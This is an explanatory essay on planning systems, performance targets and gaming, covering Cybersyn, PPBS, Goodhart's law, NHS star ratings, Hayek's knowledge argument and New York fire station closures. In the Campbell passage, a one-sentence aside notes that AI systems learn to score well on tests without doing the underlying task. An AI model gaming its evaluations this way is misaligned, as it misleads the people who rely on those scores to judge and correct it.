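On 11 September 1973 the armed forces overthrew Allende, who died that day. Officers questioned project members and tried to understand the system, then lost interest. One soldier stabbed the operations room's slides with a knife. By 1975 the new regime was privatising most of the nationalised companies and laying off 80,000 government employees, so it did not need a system meant to manage state industry while protecting jobs. It still had uses for computers, as The Nation's *The Anti-Socialist Origins of Big Data* observes.

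The coup explains why work on Cybersyn stopped, but it is almost no evidence of how good the design was. Problems that appeared while the government was still in power can't be blamed on the coup. Medina (2015), in *Rethinking algorithmic regulation*, accepts that nobody knows how the system would have worked in the long term.

Some of Cybersyn's problems could probably have been fixed. Faster computers and a direct connection to the telex network would have cut the delays. Worker training might have changed how the engineers built their models, although there is not enough evidence to say. Other problems were more fundamental. The factory models tracked materials and output, but Chile's crisis also involved hoarding, foreign pressure and political conflict. In April 1973 one of the engineers told Beer that he had not met a single manager who was really motivated by the project's central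 idea. Managers accepted the work only insofar as it made their existing methods more effective.

Beer had the same worry, and warned that month that people might take the system apart and use its tools in an old form of government, where the tools could become "instruments of oppression". He had some reason to think so, because opposition politicians had written to congratulate him on the design while rejecting its emphasis on workers, and the repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa had invited him to build similar systems.

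An election defeat might also have ended Cybersyn as a socialist project, because a conservative successor would probably have returned many firms to private owners. But that government might have kept the telex network and perhaps the statistical software. This is speculation, but it suggests that the coup destroyed more than a peaceful change of government would have.

### Two changes of leader without a coup

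In East Germany, the same party stayed in power. Its leader, Walter Ulbricht, launched the New Economic System in 1963. The reform let state enterprises make more decisions and replaced some detailed orders with guidance through profits, prices and bonuses. Cybernetics gave the reform a respectable scientific language. The philosopher Georg Klaus and others described enterprises as self-regulating parts of a larger system whose overall direction the party still set.

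In the late 1960s Ulbricht invested heavily in computing, automation and other favoured industries, and shortages grew elsewhere. The leadership began restoring detailed central control in 1970. Erich Honecker replaced Ulbricht in May 1971 with Soviet backing, and gave more weight to housing and consumer goods. Later that year Kurt Hager, the party's chief ideologist, attacked the use of cybernetics and systems theory as a substitute for Marxism-Leninism. East Germany continued to build computers and later spent heavily on microelectronics, but cybernetics no longer guided its economic reform.

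Ulbricht's removal only partly explains the end of the reform. The retreat had started while he was still in office, and the reform's economic difficulties helped his rivals remove him. His departure then removed what protection the reform had left. In Chile, by contrast, nobody staged the coup because Cybersyn had disappointed them.

The American planning-programming-budgeting system, or PPBS, is a cleaner comparison. Robert McNamara introduced it at the Pentagon in 1961. Officials set long-term objectives, grouped spending by purpose and estimated each programme's multi-year costs before preparing the annual budget. Air Force bombers and Navy missile submarines, for example, both served nuclear deterrence, so analysts could compare them directly.

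President Lyndon Johnson ordered civilian agencies to adopt PPBS in 1965. In June 1971, more than two years after Richard Nixon took office, the budget office told them they no longer had to submit its main documents. The Pentagon kept the system after McNamara, its sponsor there, left in 1968. His successors gave the armed services more say in drawing up programmes, and in 2003 the department added "execution" to the name.

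Preparation explains part of the difference. Economists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the Air Force, had worked on defence programme budgeting for years before McNamara arrived. Most civilian agencies had few trained analysts and very little time to prepare. Defence planners also had an obvious use for multi-year estimates, because weapons take years to build. A school programme and a job-training programme are much harder to put on a common scale.

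The political scientist Allen Schick put more weight on the budget process in his 1973 study of the system's end, arguing that PPBS never became part of how civilian agencies prepared and justified their budgets. Officials could write the required analyses and then negotiate over money much as before. When the budget office dropped the requirement, they had less paperwork and could still prepare their budgets. But at the Pentagon, the system had become part of how the services obtained money for their forces.

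PPBS became difficult to remove from the Pentagon, even for people who disliked it, which never happened in most civilian agencies. Its survival doesn't prove that the Pentagon spent its money well. Critics have long complained that the process is slow and rigid, and in 2024 a commission created by Congress recommended replacing it.

### Why some systems depend on a sponsor

At the Mademsa factory, the interventor, who also directed the national computer company, supported Cybersyn. Medina reports that when he left, Mademsa stopped all work on implementing it. Allende was still president and CORFO still wanted the data, so a change of regime cannot explain the decision. The factory had apparently come to depend on one manager's enthusiasm rather than on the system itself.

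The telex network had broader support because officials needed it for their own work. If it had stopped during the October strike, they would have noticed within hours, whereas a factory manager might not have noticed the loss of a warning that usually came several days late. This difference probably matters more than technical sophistication, since the telex machines were the project's oldest technology.

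Daily use is not enough to preserve a system, however, if the next government does not need what it produces. Every American administration has to divide a defence budget, so the Pentagon could adapt PPBS to new leaders. Cybersyn served a large nationalised industry that the Chilean opposition wanted to shrink. East German managers had some interest in keeping their new freedom, but the party leadership could withdraw it, and the managers had no independent court, parliament or market through which to resist. A system therefore outlasts its sponsor most easily when many people need it for routine work and the sponsor's rivals would need it too.

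## Do targets improve public services or only the reported numbers?

Managers who sent figures to Cybersyn faced few consequences for them, but Soviet managers could lose a bonus over bad figures, and English hospital managers could lose their jobs. A target works only if people care about meeting it, and people who care enough may also cheat. England's health targets of the 2000s led to a good deal of cheating. They also cut waiting times, and there is fairly good evidence that one of them saved lives.

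### Why people distort what they report

Gaming means meeting a target or improving a reported number in ways that defeat its purpose. The best-known warning about it came from Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, who wrote in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once policy makers put pressure on it "for control purposes". He was thinking of the link between the money supply and the rest of the economy, which had looked stable until governments tried to use it to guide policy. Goodhart's law now usually means that a measure tends to become less useful as an indicator once someone uses it for control.

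The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion in 1976, partly from studies of schools and policing. The more people use a social indicator to make decisions, he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". He added that it would also become more likely to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". If teachers drill pupils in the answers to a test, the score stops showing what the pupils know, which is Goodhart's point. The pupils also miss other lessons, which is Campbell's. (Engineers have the same trouble with AI systems that learn to score well on a test without doing the task behind it.)

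Soviet planners gave managers a reason to hide capacity by basing each year's target on the previous year's output. A manager who produced as much as possible would get a harder target the next year, a problem known as the ratchet effect. *What's measured is what matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) quotes the economist Alec Nove's remark that a wise director fulfils the plan by 105% but never by 125%.

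Martin Weitzman put the manager's choice into a model in 1980. The manager earns a bonus b for each unit of output above the target, and the planners add a fraction λ of any excess to the next target. An extra unit brings in b now but reduces later bonuses. If the manager discounts future income at a rate r per year, the extra unit is worth only:

b × r ÷ (r + λ)

Suppose the bonus is 100 roubles a tonne, the planners add 30% of any excess to the next target, and the manager discounts the future at 10% a year. An extra tonne is then worth 100 × 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 25 roubles to the manager. A manager who expects to move on soon cares less about later targets, so if the discount rate is 100%, the same tonne is worth about 77 roubles. Moving managers often should therefore weaken the ratchet, but it also benefits those who run down the machinery and leave before it breaks.

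Planners can avoid the ratchet by giving everyone the same fixed target, but then results tend to bunch around it. Managers just below the target try harder, and those well above it can relax. Bevan and Hood point out that attempts to fix either problem usually make the other worse.

A target can distort work even when the numbers are reported honestly, if it covers only part of a job. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in 1991 with what economists call the multitask model. Suppose a teacher will work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary and doesn't mind how she divides them between test practice and other lessons. Pupils need both, so let their benefit be the hours of one multiplied by the hours of the other. An even split gives 20 × 20 = 400. If the school pays her a bonus, however small, for test scores, she does best by spending all her time on practice. She may even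 work 44 hours, but the benefit is then 44 × 0 = 0, so the school would do better to pay no bonus.

That extreme result depends on her not caring which lessons she teaches. If she values the other lessons, she may give up only half an hour of them for each extra hour of practice. A modest bonus that adds 8 hours of practice then gives 28 × 16 = 448, which is better than no bonus. A stronger bonus that adds 24 hours gives 44 × 8 = 352, which is worse. In this model, weak incentives therefore work better than strong ones in jobs where much of the important work is hard to measure. It can also help to divide jobs so that some people do the measurable work and others do the rest.

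### Inflated growth figures

Some officials report false numbers, and those who report honestly may be punished for it. The Becker Friedman Institute's *How much should we trust the dictator's GDP growth estimates* notes that the Soviet government executed the officials in charge of the 1937 census because it disliked their results. During China's Great Leap Forward in the late 1950s, local officials reported harvests far larger than the real ones. The state took grain from the villages based on those reports, which worsened the famine.

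False reporting is difficult to study because the government that publishes the figures usually controls the evidence. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, avoided this problem by using satellite records of lights at night. Places generally become brighter as their economies grow, and governments can't easily fake the light. Martinez used data on 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 to measure how much reported growth accompanied a given increase in light. If all governments were equally honest, this amount should be similar in democracies and autocracies, after allowing for differences such as economic structure.

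Autocracies reported more growth for the same increase in light. Martinez estimates that they overstate annual growth by about 35%, so a true rate of 2% is reported as 2.7%. He told the Harris School of Public Policy that democracies make up five of the 20 fastest-growing economies in the official figures, but ten after the adjustment.

The best evidence that the gap reflects exaggerated growth figures is its timing. Martinez's earlier draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2017), finds that the gap widens in years of low growth, before elections, and after a country loses its eligibility for foreign aid and with it a reason to look poor. Growth might also produce less light in autocracies because their economies differ, for example if they build steelworks rather than shopping streets, but such a difference should not come and go like this. The satellite data are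 noisy, so the existence of the gap is better established than the exact figure of 35%.

The method also cannot identify who inflated the numbers. Local officials may have deceived the central government, or the central government may have deceived everyone else. The rulers would be governing on false information only in the first case.

### Star ratings in England

In 2000 the British government began to shorten the maximum time that patients in England could wait for planned hospital treatment. According to the Office of Health Economics, the limit fell from 18 months in 2000 to 6 months in 2005 and 18 weeks in 2008. From 2001 the government also gave each hospital trust a public rating of zero to three stars, and it later extended the ratings to ambulance services and other health bodies. The ratings depended mostly on a few key targets and less on a longer list of other measures.

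Trusts with three stars got more freedom from supervision. Bevan and Hamblin (2009) report in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* that the health secretary called the first twelve hospitals with no stars the "dirty dozen", and that six of their chief executives lost their jobs. Nurses at one zero-rated hospital asked for changing rooms because people accosted them in the street when they were in uniform. Critics called the system "targets and terror".

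From 1996, ambulance services had a target of reaching 75% of calls about possibly life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Few met it before it became part of the star ratings in 2002, and Bevan and Hamblin's figures show that the ratings made a large difference.

| Standard | Place in the star ratings | Services meeting it, 2000–01 | Services meeting it, 2004–05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of life-threatening calls within 8 minutes | Key target | 3 of 32 | 26 of 31 |
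| 95% of life-threatening calls within 14 minutes (urban) or 19 (rural) | Key target | 19 of 32 | 25 of 31 |
| 75% of other emergency calls within 8 minutes | None | 1 of 32 | 1 of 31 |

Some of the reported improvement was false. Inspectors plotted the response times and expected the number of calls to fall gradually with each extra minute. In some services, the number jumped at eight minutes and then dropped suddenly. The inspectors used the number of calls that took between seven and eight minutes to predict how many should have taken between eight and nine, and often found far fewer. Staff in about a third of services had "corrected" late times to bring them under the eight-minute limit.

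Bevan and Hamblin report that even the most dramatic "corrections" to response times improved an ambulance service's result by at most 6%, compared with gains of up to 20% since 1999. On that evidence, most of the improvement was real. But the estimate covers only altered times, and services also decided themselves which calls were life-threatening. The proportion of calls they put in that category ranged from under 10% to over 50%, and inspectors found firm evidence that one service had classified calls to suit the target. A government audit in 2006 found that six of 31 services had recorded times inaccurately, and that some had changed a call's category after the job to fit the response time.

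Emergency departments had to admit, transfer or discharge nearly all patients within four hours. The share of patients who stayed longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. But Bevan and Hood report that in 2004–05, when the official figure for patients seen within four hours was 96%, only 77% of patients in a national survey said they had been seen that quickly. Patients can misjudge time, but 19 percentage points is a large gap. The survey figure had still risen from 69% two years earlier, so patients noticed an improvement too, though a smaller one than hospitals reported.

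Hospitals also gamed the targets in ways other than holding patients in ambulances. Some cancelled operations and drafted in extra staff for the period when officials measured their performance. Under another target, emergency patients had to get a bed within 12 hours, and staff met it by moving trolleys into hallways and counting them as beds.

The worst documented harm occurred at an eye clinic that met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result, yet the clinic's reported performance would have looked excellent. Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts this shift of effort from unmeasured to measured work.

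Nobody knows how common such behaviour was. National auditors found in 2001 that nine trusts had wrongly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. A later check of 41 trusts found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three. Bevan and Hood estimated that between 7% and 33% of organisations gamed their targets, depending on the study, but these studies were scattered. Ministers had little reason to order a systematic inquiry, because they also wanted good figures. Soviet ministries had gone along with their factories' false reports for much the same reason.

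### Were patients better off?

Comparing England with Scotland is one way to separate real gains from reported ones. Scotland shared England's health policy until devolution in 1999, then chose not to adopt star ratings. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) compared the two countries between 1997 and 2004, leaving out the year of transition. It used a method called difference-in-differences, subtracting the change in Scotland from the change in England. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both countries equally, such as a new surgical technique.

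The average wait for planned treatment fell by 13 days relative to Scotland. The longest waits fell much more, by 55 days at the 90th percentile (the wait that only one patient in ten exceeded), while the shortest rose by about a day. Hospitals cut waits mainly by treating more people, as planned admissions rose by 11% relative to Scotland. Emergency admissions and lengths of stay showed no sign of neglect.

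Deaths within 30 days of admission also fell by 0.33 percentage points relative to Scotland, against an average death rate of 1.7%. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that hospitals cut waits by giving worse care, though the targets may not have caused the fall.

Propper and colleagues then compared English hospitals. They measured the pressure on each hospital by the share of its waiting patients who would breach the target within three months unless treated. At an average hospital, each extra percentage point of pressure led to about 40 more admissions a quarter, but also to about 14 more removals from the waiting list and 8 more suspensions, which paused a patient's recorded wait while the patient was supposedly unready for treatment. Some of these removals and suspensions were probably legitimate. But the data on deaths mostly covered treated patients, so they would not show harm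 to patients removed from the list.

*Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) shows that long waits in England fell relative to Scotland in both published and unpublished data, but the size of the fall differs between the two, so the exact gain is uncertain. According to Bevan and Hood, almost nobody on an English waiting list in March 2003 had waited more than 12 months for admission, compared with 10% of patients in Scotland and 16% in Wales.

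Wales is an even closer comparison for ambulances, because it adopted the same eight-minute target but did not rank its services or punish failure. Using English definitions would have changed the number of urgent Welsh calls by only 0.6%. Wales kept missing the target and lowered it to 65% and then 60%, which it missed as well. It spent more per person than rural services in England and got worse results.

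Bevan helped to develop the star ratings while working at the health inspectorate, so he was not a neutral judge of them. But he also did as much as anyone to document the gaming, which makes his findings in their favour more credible. He and Hamblin attribute the difference mainly to public embarrassment. They cite an experiment in which researchers published quality scores for 24 hospitals in Wisconsin, sent a second group their scores privately and gave a third group no scores. The hospitals whose scores were public made the greatest effort to improve. Patients did not leave the poor performers, but managers were worried about their reputations.

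The four-hour target was harder to evaluate because it applied to every English hospital at once. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019) examined 24.7 million visits to emergency departments between 2011 and 2013 and found a large spike in departures just before four hours. They set aside waits between 180 and 400 minutes and used the rest of the distribution to estimate what those waits would have been without the target. They estimated that the target cut the average wait in that range by 21 minutes, and by 59 minutes for patients who would otherwise have stayed past four hours but now left before then.

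Gruber and colleagues found that, among patients who left shortly before the limit, the death rate within 30 days was 14% (0.4 percentage points) lower than the mix of people in that group would predict. The reduction shrank to about 3% after a year. Hospitals also admitted more patients, apparently just to stop the clock, since these admissions led to little extra treatment. The additional admissions still raised inpatient costs by about 5%. If the benefit lasted only one year, the policy cost roughly $43,000 for each year of life saved.

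This estimate would be misleading if doctors had hurried the healthier patients, because that alone would lower the death rate before the limit. Age and predicted risk of death showed no sign of this, and the hurried patients had slightly worse medical histories, which would if anything make the estimate too cautious. The method also holds staffing and equipment constant, so it measures the cut-off's short-run effect and leaves out the wider changes hospitals had made since 2004.

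Shorter waits seem to explain the lower death rate better than extra admissions do. Deaths fell most among the patient groups whose waits fell most, while groups with a larger rise in admissions did no better. In a summary for VoxEU, Gruber and colleagues accept that this comparison does not prove causation. Scimex's *When emergency department wait times exceed 5 hours, more people die* also links longer waits to more deaths, describing a study of every patient admitted through a major emergency department in England between April 2016 and March 2018. Open Forum reports that four-hour limits in Australia reduced overcrowding, but that researchers could not establish whether they reduced deaths.

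Some of the spike in patients leaving emergency departments around the four-hour target was gaming, but much of it came from doctors making decisions sooner than they otherwise would have, which was probably good for patients. A spike like this is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that a target has failed.

LSE's *Improving public services through ambitious targets and tough sanctions for failure* argues that tough targets can work when they measure something important directly and are hard to manipulate. Its example is hospital waits, which patients want shortened. Police targets often measure public safety only indirectly, so pressure to meet them can make policing worse. This seems broadly right, although the ambulance case shows that even recorded times are easier to manipulate than they look. Scotland later held its managers more firmly to their targets and caught up with England,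 which strengthens the case that targets made a difference.

### League tables and waiting lists since 2025

England returned to public rankings in September 2025, when NHS England began publishing quarterly league tables of trusts. The Health Foundation's *Snakes and ladders* (2026) identifies five problems in the latest results for acute hospitals and concludes that the tables need to be simpler and more consistent. In any ranking, a hospital can fall several places only because others have improved. If the method also keeps changing, the public can't tell whether a poorly performing hospital is recovering, and its managers have less reason to fear or value its rank.

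Health Policy Insight notes that the government also wants to restore the 18-week limit by 2029. The Institute for Government's *Performance Tracker 2026* (2026) finds that the health service has stabilised under Labour but is unlikely to achieve any of the government's goals, because the goals compete with one another. Too many targets may be part of the problem. Nuffield Trust's *Improving access to treatment* (2024) found that the service was missing nine of the eleven waiting-time targets in its constitution handbook, and argued for a limited number that reflect how much care it can provide. Managers who cannot meet a target honestly must either miss it or manipulate the figures.

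Small improvements are also easy to publicise selectively. On 12 November 2026 NHS England advertised better hospital performance on social media. Lister (2026), in *Latest NHS England PR spin misfires as resources fall short of demand*, replied that the improvement was tiny and appeared only when the figures were viewed in certain ways. Lister writes for a campaign site that opposes current funding levels, but anyone can check this sort of claim by measuring the change from a different starting date.

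Waiting lists pose a harder problem because a list gets shorter both when a hospital treats a patient and when it deletes a name. In 2025 NHS England paid trusts to check their lists and remove people who no longer needed to be there, a process known as validation. Much of this is sensible, since some patients have died, had treatment elsewhere or appear on the list twice. But a payment for each removal rewards wrong removals as much as right ones, and the total number of removals doesn't distinguish between them. A better test would follow a random sample of removed patients and count how many still needed treatment or soon came back with a new referral.

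### Ways to reduce gaming

Bevan and Hood complained of an "audit hole" in the English system because many bodies inspected hospitals, but hardly anyone routinely checked the data behind the ratings. They wanted an independent office to check it. But audits need consequences. Inspectors had already identified Wiltshire's ambulance service as one of the worst offenders when its control-room staff altered the response times for nearly 600 urgent calls between April 2005 and July 2006.

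Random checks cost less than complete ones and are harder to prepare for. Bevan and Hood compare them to speed cameras, since drivers may know where the cameras are but not which ones are switched on. The penalty for cheating must be large enough to offset the low chance of getting caught. If auditors examine 5% of returns and catch every false one they examine, a manager who weighs only the average outcome will cheat unless the penalty is at least 20 times the gain.

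Unpredictability matters most when people are determined to avoid detection. The English family doctor Harold Shipman murdered at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998. A statistical test on past death records would have picked him out in 1988. Bevan and Hood suspect that he would have kept his killings below any threshold he knew about, while the same test would have put innocent doctors under suspicion.

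Governments could announce broad standards in advance and choose the exact measures afterwards. This would make it harder to game a particular number, but hospitals could no longer plan for years around a limit they knew was coming, which was much of what made the English targets effective. Frequent changes would also make league tables harder to follow. It seems better to keep the main measure stable and vary the checks on it.

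A second measure of the same thing can serve as one of those checks. Bevan and Hamblin suggest tracking how often ambulance crews restart the hearts of patients in cardiac arrest. If response times improved but this rate did not, someone should find out why. Patient surveys provided a similar check on reported performance against the four-hour target, and night-time lights provided one on reported economic growth. Such checks work best while nobody's career depends on them, because Goodhart's law applies to the second measure as well.

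Publishing more data will not necessarily make official claims easier to check. NHS England's *Statistical publications consultation* (2026) says that the organisation publishes more than 200 sets of reports and plans to reduce the number. Having fewer reports could make the remaining ones easier to check, provided NHS England keeps the figures that outsiders use to test official claims.

Inspectors can also learn things that nobody has put into a report. In the 1990s the children's heart surgery unit at Bristol Royal Infirmary had very high death rates, and its staff were distressed. Bevan and Hood think a visit might have uncovered the problem when statistics alone did not. They cite research on nursing homes in the United States and Australia, where inspectors got a useful tip-off from a member of staff on nearly every visit.

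## What knowledge does a central office fail to collect?

Inspectors who visit a nursing home can notice things its staff never wrote down, but no ministry can visit every workplace in a country. More careful audits would not help much, because an audit only checks what people have reported. Friedrich Hayek based his case against central planning on this unreported knowledge, and the political scientist James Scott later used a similar idea to explain why many ambitious state projects went wrong.

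### Hayek's three claims

Ludwig von Mises started the debate in 1920 by claiming that a socialist state could not plan rationally. Without a market in machines and raw materials, these goods would have no prices, so planners could not tell whether a bridge should use more steel or more labour. The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that a planning board could set the prices itself and correct them by trial and error.

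Hayek's first claim in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) is that knowledge is dispersed. Nobody has all the facts a planner needs, because they exist as incomplete and sometimes contradictory pieces in the minds of millions of people. If planners already knew what everyone wanted, what resources existed and how to use them, he wrote, finding the best plan would be a matter of pure logic.

Hayek was more interested in "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place" than in scientific knowledge, which he accepted a panel of experts might judge best, although someone would still have to choose the experts. A shipper, for example, can make a living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty. Such knowledge matters because conditions keep changing. If they didn't, planners could draw up one good plan and stick to it. Most of this change doesn't show up in national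 statistics. Total output looks steady only because one supplier steps in whenever another fails to deliver.

Second, he claims that some of this knowledge cannot be expressed in figures. Statistics lump together things that differ in location and quality, and those differences may matter a great deal for a particular job. Planners would therefore have to leave many decisions to the "man on the spot".

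That person also needs some information about the rest of the economy, which Hayek thought prices could provide. If a source of tin runs out, or somebody finds a new use for the metal, its price rises. Manufacturers then use less tin or switch to substitutes, whose prices rise in turn. Hardly any of these manufacturers need to know what happened. Hayek claimed only that people would move in the right direction, not that the outcome would be perfect.

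The third claim, that some knowledge comes into existence only when people act, barely appears in the 1945 essay. Hayek mentions "a process by which knowledge is constantly communicated and acquired", and developed the point in a 1968 lecture on competition as a discovery procedure. A baker can't be sure that people on a street will buy rye bread at a given price until she offers it for sale. A planner who had collected everything anyone knew the day before still wouldn't know whether it would sell.

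Much of the knowledge Hayek described under the second claim is easy to write down. Anyone can record that a ship has room for 200 tonnes of cargo. In 1945 that note would have been out of date before a ministry could tabulate it. A modern database can list every ship separately and update the entries by the hour, so this part of the claim has weakened. Knowledge that the shipper has but cannot express is much harder to collect.

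### Skill and local practice

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the standard account of tacit knowledge, which he summed up in 1966 as the fact that we can know more than we can tell. One of his examples is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall steers into the fall, and for a given angle of imbalance, the curvature of the turn must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Almost no cyclist knows this rule, and learning it doesn't help anyone ride.

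A central office can have a correct description of a skill and still be unable to teach it, although AI systems that learn from examples may partly overcome this limit. The office can often still check the result, just as an examiner who can't explain how to balance on a bicycle can see whether a candidate falls off.

Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) uses the Greek word *metis* for practical skill that people acquire by dealing with a particular place. In one example, Native Americans advised settlers in New England to plant maize when the oak leaves were the size of a squirrel's ear. This advice fits in a sentence, so local knowledge is not always tacit. But the advice is useful because leaves open later where spring comes later, and a ministry that issued one planting date for a whole region would lose that adjustment.

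James C. Scott's best-known case is German forestry. In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony wanted to predict their revenue from timber. Foresters sorted trees into size classes and used tables of the wood in a standard tree of each class to calculate how much a forest held. They then remade the forests to fit the tables, clearing the undergrowth and planting Norway spruce of the same age in straight rows. Villagers lost grazing, firewood and medicinal plants.

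The first generation of spruce grew well, partly because it drew on soil that the old mixed forest had built up. The trees took about 80 years to mature, so the damage became clear only with the second planting. Scott cites an estimate by the forester Richard Plochmann that output fell by 20% to 30% over two or three generations.

This is good evidence that a simplified plan can leave out something important, but weaker evidence that local people knew better. Villagers knew what they took from the forest, but nobody knew what a century of pure spruce would do to the soil. People found out by planting it, as Hayek's third claim would suggest, and professional foresters measured the loss.

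### Can computers or large firms answer Hayek?

Lange's planning board would raise the price of anything in short supply and lower the price of anything that piled up. Factory managers would respond using their own knowledge, so the scheme partly answers the objection that a central office can't collect dispersed knowledge. It would work better for coal than for machines made to order, because a board can't easily observe a shortage when every item is different.

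Hayek and others had objected in the 1930s that planners could never solve the millions of equations involved. In "The Computer and the Market", published in 1967 after his death, Lange replied that an electronic computer could solve them in less than a second. He was right that calculation would get much easier. But the argument in Hayek's 1945 essay did not depend on calculation being hard, and a faster computer does not supply the numbers that go into the equations.

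The computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell tried to deal with the data as well, starting with *Towards a New Socialism* (1993). Their method tracks physical inputs. Suppose a tonne of steel takes 0.6 tonnes of coal, a tonne of coal takes 0.1 tonnes of steel, and the public wants 100 tonnes of steel. That requires 60 tonnes of coal, which requires another 6 tonnes of steel, which requires 3.6 tonnes of coal, and so on. The additions soon become tiny, and the totals settle at about 106.4 tonnes of steel and 63.8 tonnes of coal. In general:

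x = Ax + d

Here x is the total output of each product, A is the table of inputs per unit, and d is what final users want. With 10 million products, each made from about 100 others, the table has a billion nonzero entries. If every round of the calculation halves the remaining error, 20 rounds reduce it about a millionfold. That takes 20 billion multiplications, which an ordinary laptop can do in minutes.

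In a later essay on Hayek, Cockshott and Cottrell argued that firms' own records already hold most of the necessary data, and that a planning network could gather it with fewer messages than a market needs to settle prices. This is a serious answer to the dispersion claim for goods that firms already count. It is a much weaker answer to the second claim, because the table can include only what somebody can measure. The table also has no row for a product that nobody has made yet. To find out what consumers want, Cockshott and Cottrell would sell goods at prices that clear the shelves and then expand production of whatever sells for more than its labour cost. This amounts to keeping a limited market because planners can't know people's tastes in advance.

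A recent simulation makes planning look much better than it probably is. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compared a computer planner with two simulated markets in 15 artificial economies, and the planner did better in all of them. On a combined score for harms such as unmet needs and inequality, the planner's average loss in the first ten economies was 0.10, against 0.31 for the basic market. But the planner was given the table of production inputs, which the market firms did not use, and in a representative economy about 41% of sectors had no firm at all. Nobody could invent anything, because innovation entered only as a penalty. Fernández Salguero acknowledges these problems and does not claim that the results show planning to be superior. The simulation tests calculation but leaves out most of what Hayek thought was difficult.

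Large firms are a more persuasive reply because they already plan on a huge scale. A supermarket chain sends thousands of products to its branches by instruction, without making the branches bid for them. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (Gogoll, 2026) reviews research on how firms use scattered knowledge. Michael Jensen and William Meckling, for example, argued that firms should give decisions to the people whose knowledge is hard to pass on, even though this makes those people harder to control.

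Firms thus show that a head office can collect dispersed knowledge about stock that a scanner can count. They handle the problem in the second claim largely as Hayek recommended, by leaving decisions to people on the spot. The problem in the third claim is less serious for a single firm because the firm can use prices set outside it, and a rival can try an idea that its managers rejected. A government that planned the whole economy would have neither outside prices nor rivals.

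Gogoll also describes an obstacle that Hayek did not discuss. A software developer may know that a system keeps deleted data for 72 hours and see this only as a technical trade-off, although it also affects users' privacy. The developer therefore has no reason to report it, and managers don't know to ask. Specialists who do speak up may carry little weight outside their own field, as clinicians found when the NHS designed its computer systems.

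### New York's fire stations

Fire alarms in New York rose from 116,000 in 1963 to 227,000 in 1968, while firefighting resources hardly changed. In 1968 the city hired the RAND Corporation to help. Green and Kolesar defend the work that followed, in which Kolesar took part, in *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science* (2004).

The team's most useful result was the square root law, which estimates how far fire engines have to travel:

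average distance ≈ k × √(area ÷ number of free companies)

A company is a crew with its engine or ladder truck, and k is a constant that depends on factors such as street layout. Suppose k is 0.6. In a crowded district of 4 square miles with 16 free companies, the average distance is 0.30 miles, and closing one company adds 0.01. In a suburb of 16 square miles with four free companies, the average is 1.2 miles, and closing one adds 0.19. On this measure, closing a company does far less harm in the crowded district, even if that company is one of the busiest in the city.

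But busy companies are often out at other fires. If half of the 16 are away at any time, the average distance in the crowded district is 0.42 miles. Closing one company then adds 0.03 miles if the others take over its work, three times as much as before. The law allows for this because it is based only on the number of free companies. The firehouse-siting model, which later played a central role in the closings, calculated response times as if every company were waiting in its station.

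In November 1972 the department disbanded six of its 375 companies and moved seven others. More cuts followed as the city ran short of money. By 1978 the department had closed 24 company locations and permanently disbanded ten of the companies, according to Green and Kolesar.

The journalist Joe Flood argued in *The Fires* (2010) that such decisions let ordinary fires destroy much of the Bronx. Part of his case, according to Kirkus Reviews, is that the reformers lacked the local knowledge of the machine politicians they had replaced. His most damaging charge, as a review in New Politics explains, is that RAND redesigned its models on the instructions of the fire chief, John O'Hagan, to compare companies in poor districts only with one another. According to the review, the least-used companies were in comfortable parts of Queens and Staten Island and in city councilmen's neighbourhoods. If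 so, a poor district would lose a company however busy its companies were compared with those elsewhere.

Rodrick and Deborah Wallace had criticized RAND's models decades earlier. *Fire Department Performance Management*, published by the fire officers' union (UFOA), lists their objections. They argued that RAND should have judged the fire service by deaths, injuries and damage rather than calculated travel time, and that it had checked its formulas only against its own simulation.

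It is hard to accuse the researchers themselves of ignorance. Green and Kolesar report that the team went to fires, slept in firehouses, sat beside dispatchers and spent months cleaning five years of alarm records that nobody had analysed. These outsiders also produced knowledge that nobody in the department had, by measuring how fast its engines travelled, although some firefighters threw the stopwatches against the walls. Travel distance was also a sensible thing to measure. RAND's *Fire Severity and Response Distance* used data on 115,000 fires and found that the estimated share of fires that were serious on arrival rose with distance in nine of ten cases. This implies that longer journeys did some harm.

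Flood's larger claim, that the closings caused most of the destruction, is doubtful. Alarms had nearly doubled before the 1972 cuts. Catherine O'Hagan Wolfe's *"The Fires..." by Joe Flood* also corrects one of his most striking statistics, that one Bronx census tract had 836 buildings in 1970 and nine in 1980. Census data show 836 housing units in 1970 and 1,009 in 1980. Wolfe is a relative of the fire chief, but her housing figures can be checked against the census. She adds that fire deaths in the city fell from 310 in 1970 to 245 in 1975, despite a smaller force. The city was also losing residents, so this doesn't prove that the cuts were harmless.

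Another explanation is that landlords burned their own buildings for the insurance money. Metropolitics' *The Burning of the Bronx*, a review of Bench Ansfield's *Born in Flames* (2025), notes that public housing almost entirely escaped the arson wave. So did thousands of homes that the city had taken over from landlords who owed taxes. Slow fire engines would have put those homes at risk too. Public housing may have been harder to burn, but that is less likely to explain why the homes the city took over escaped.

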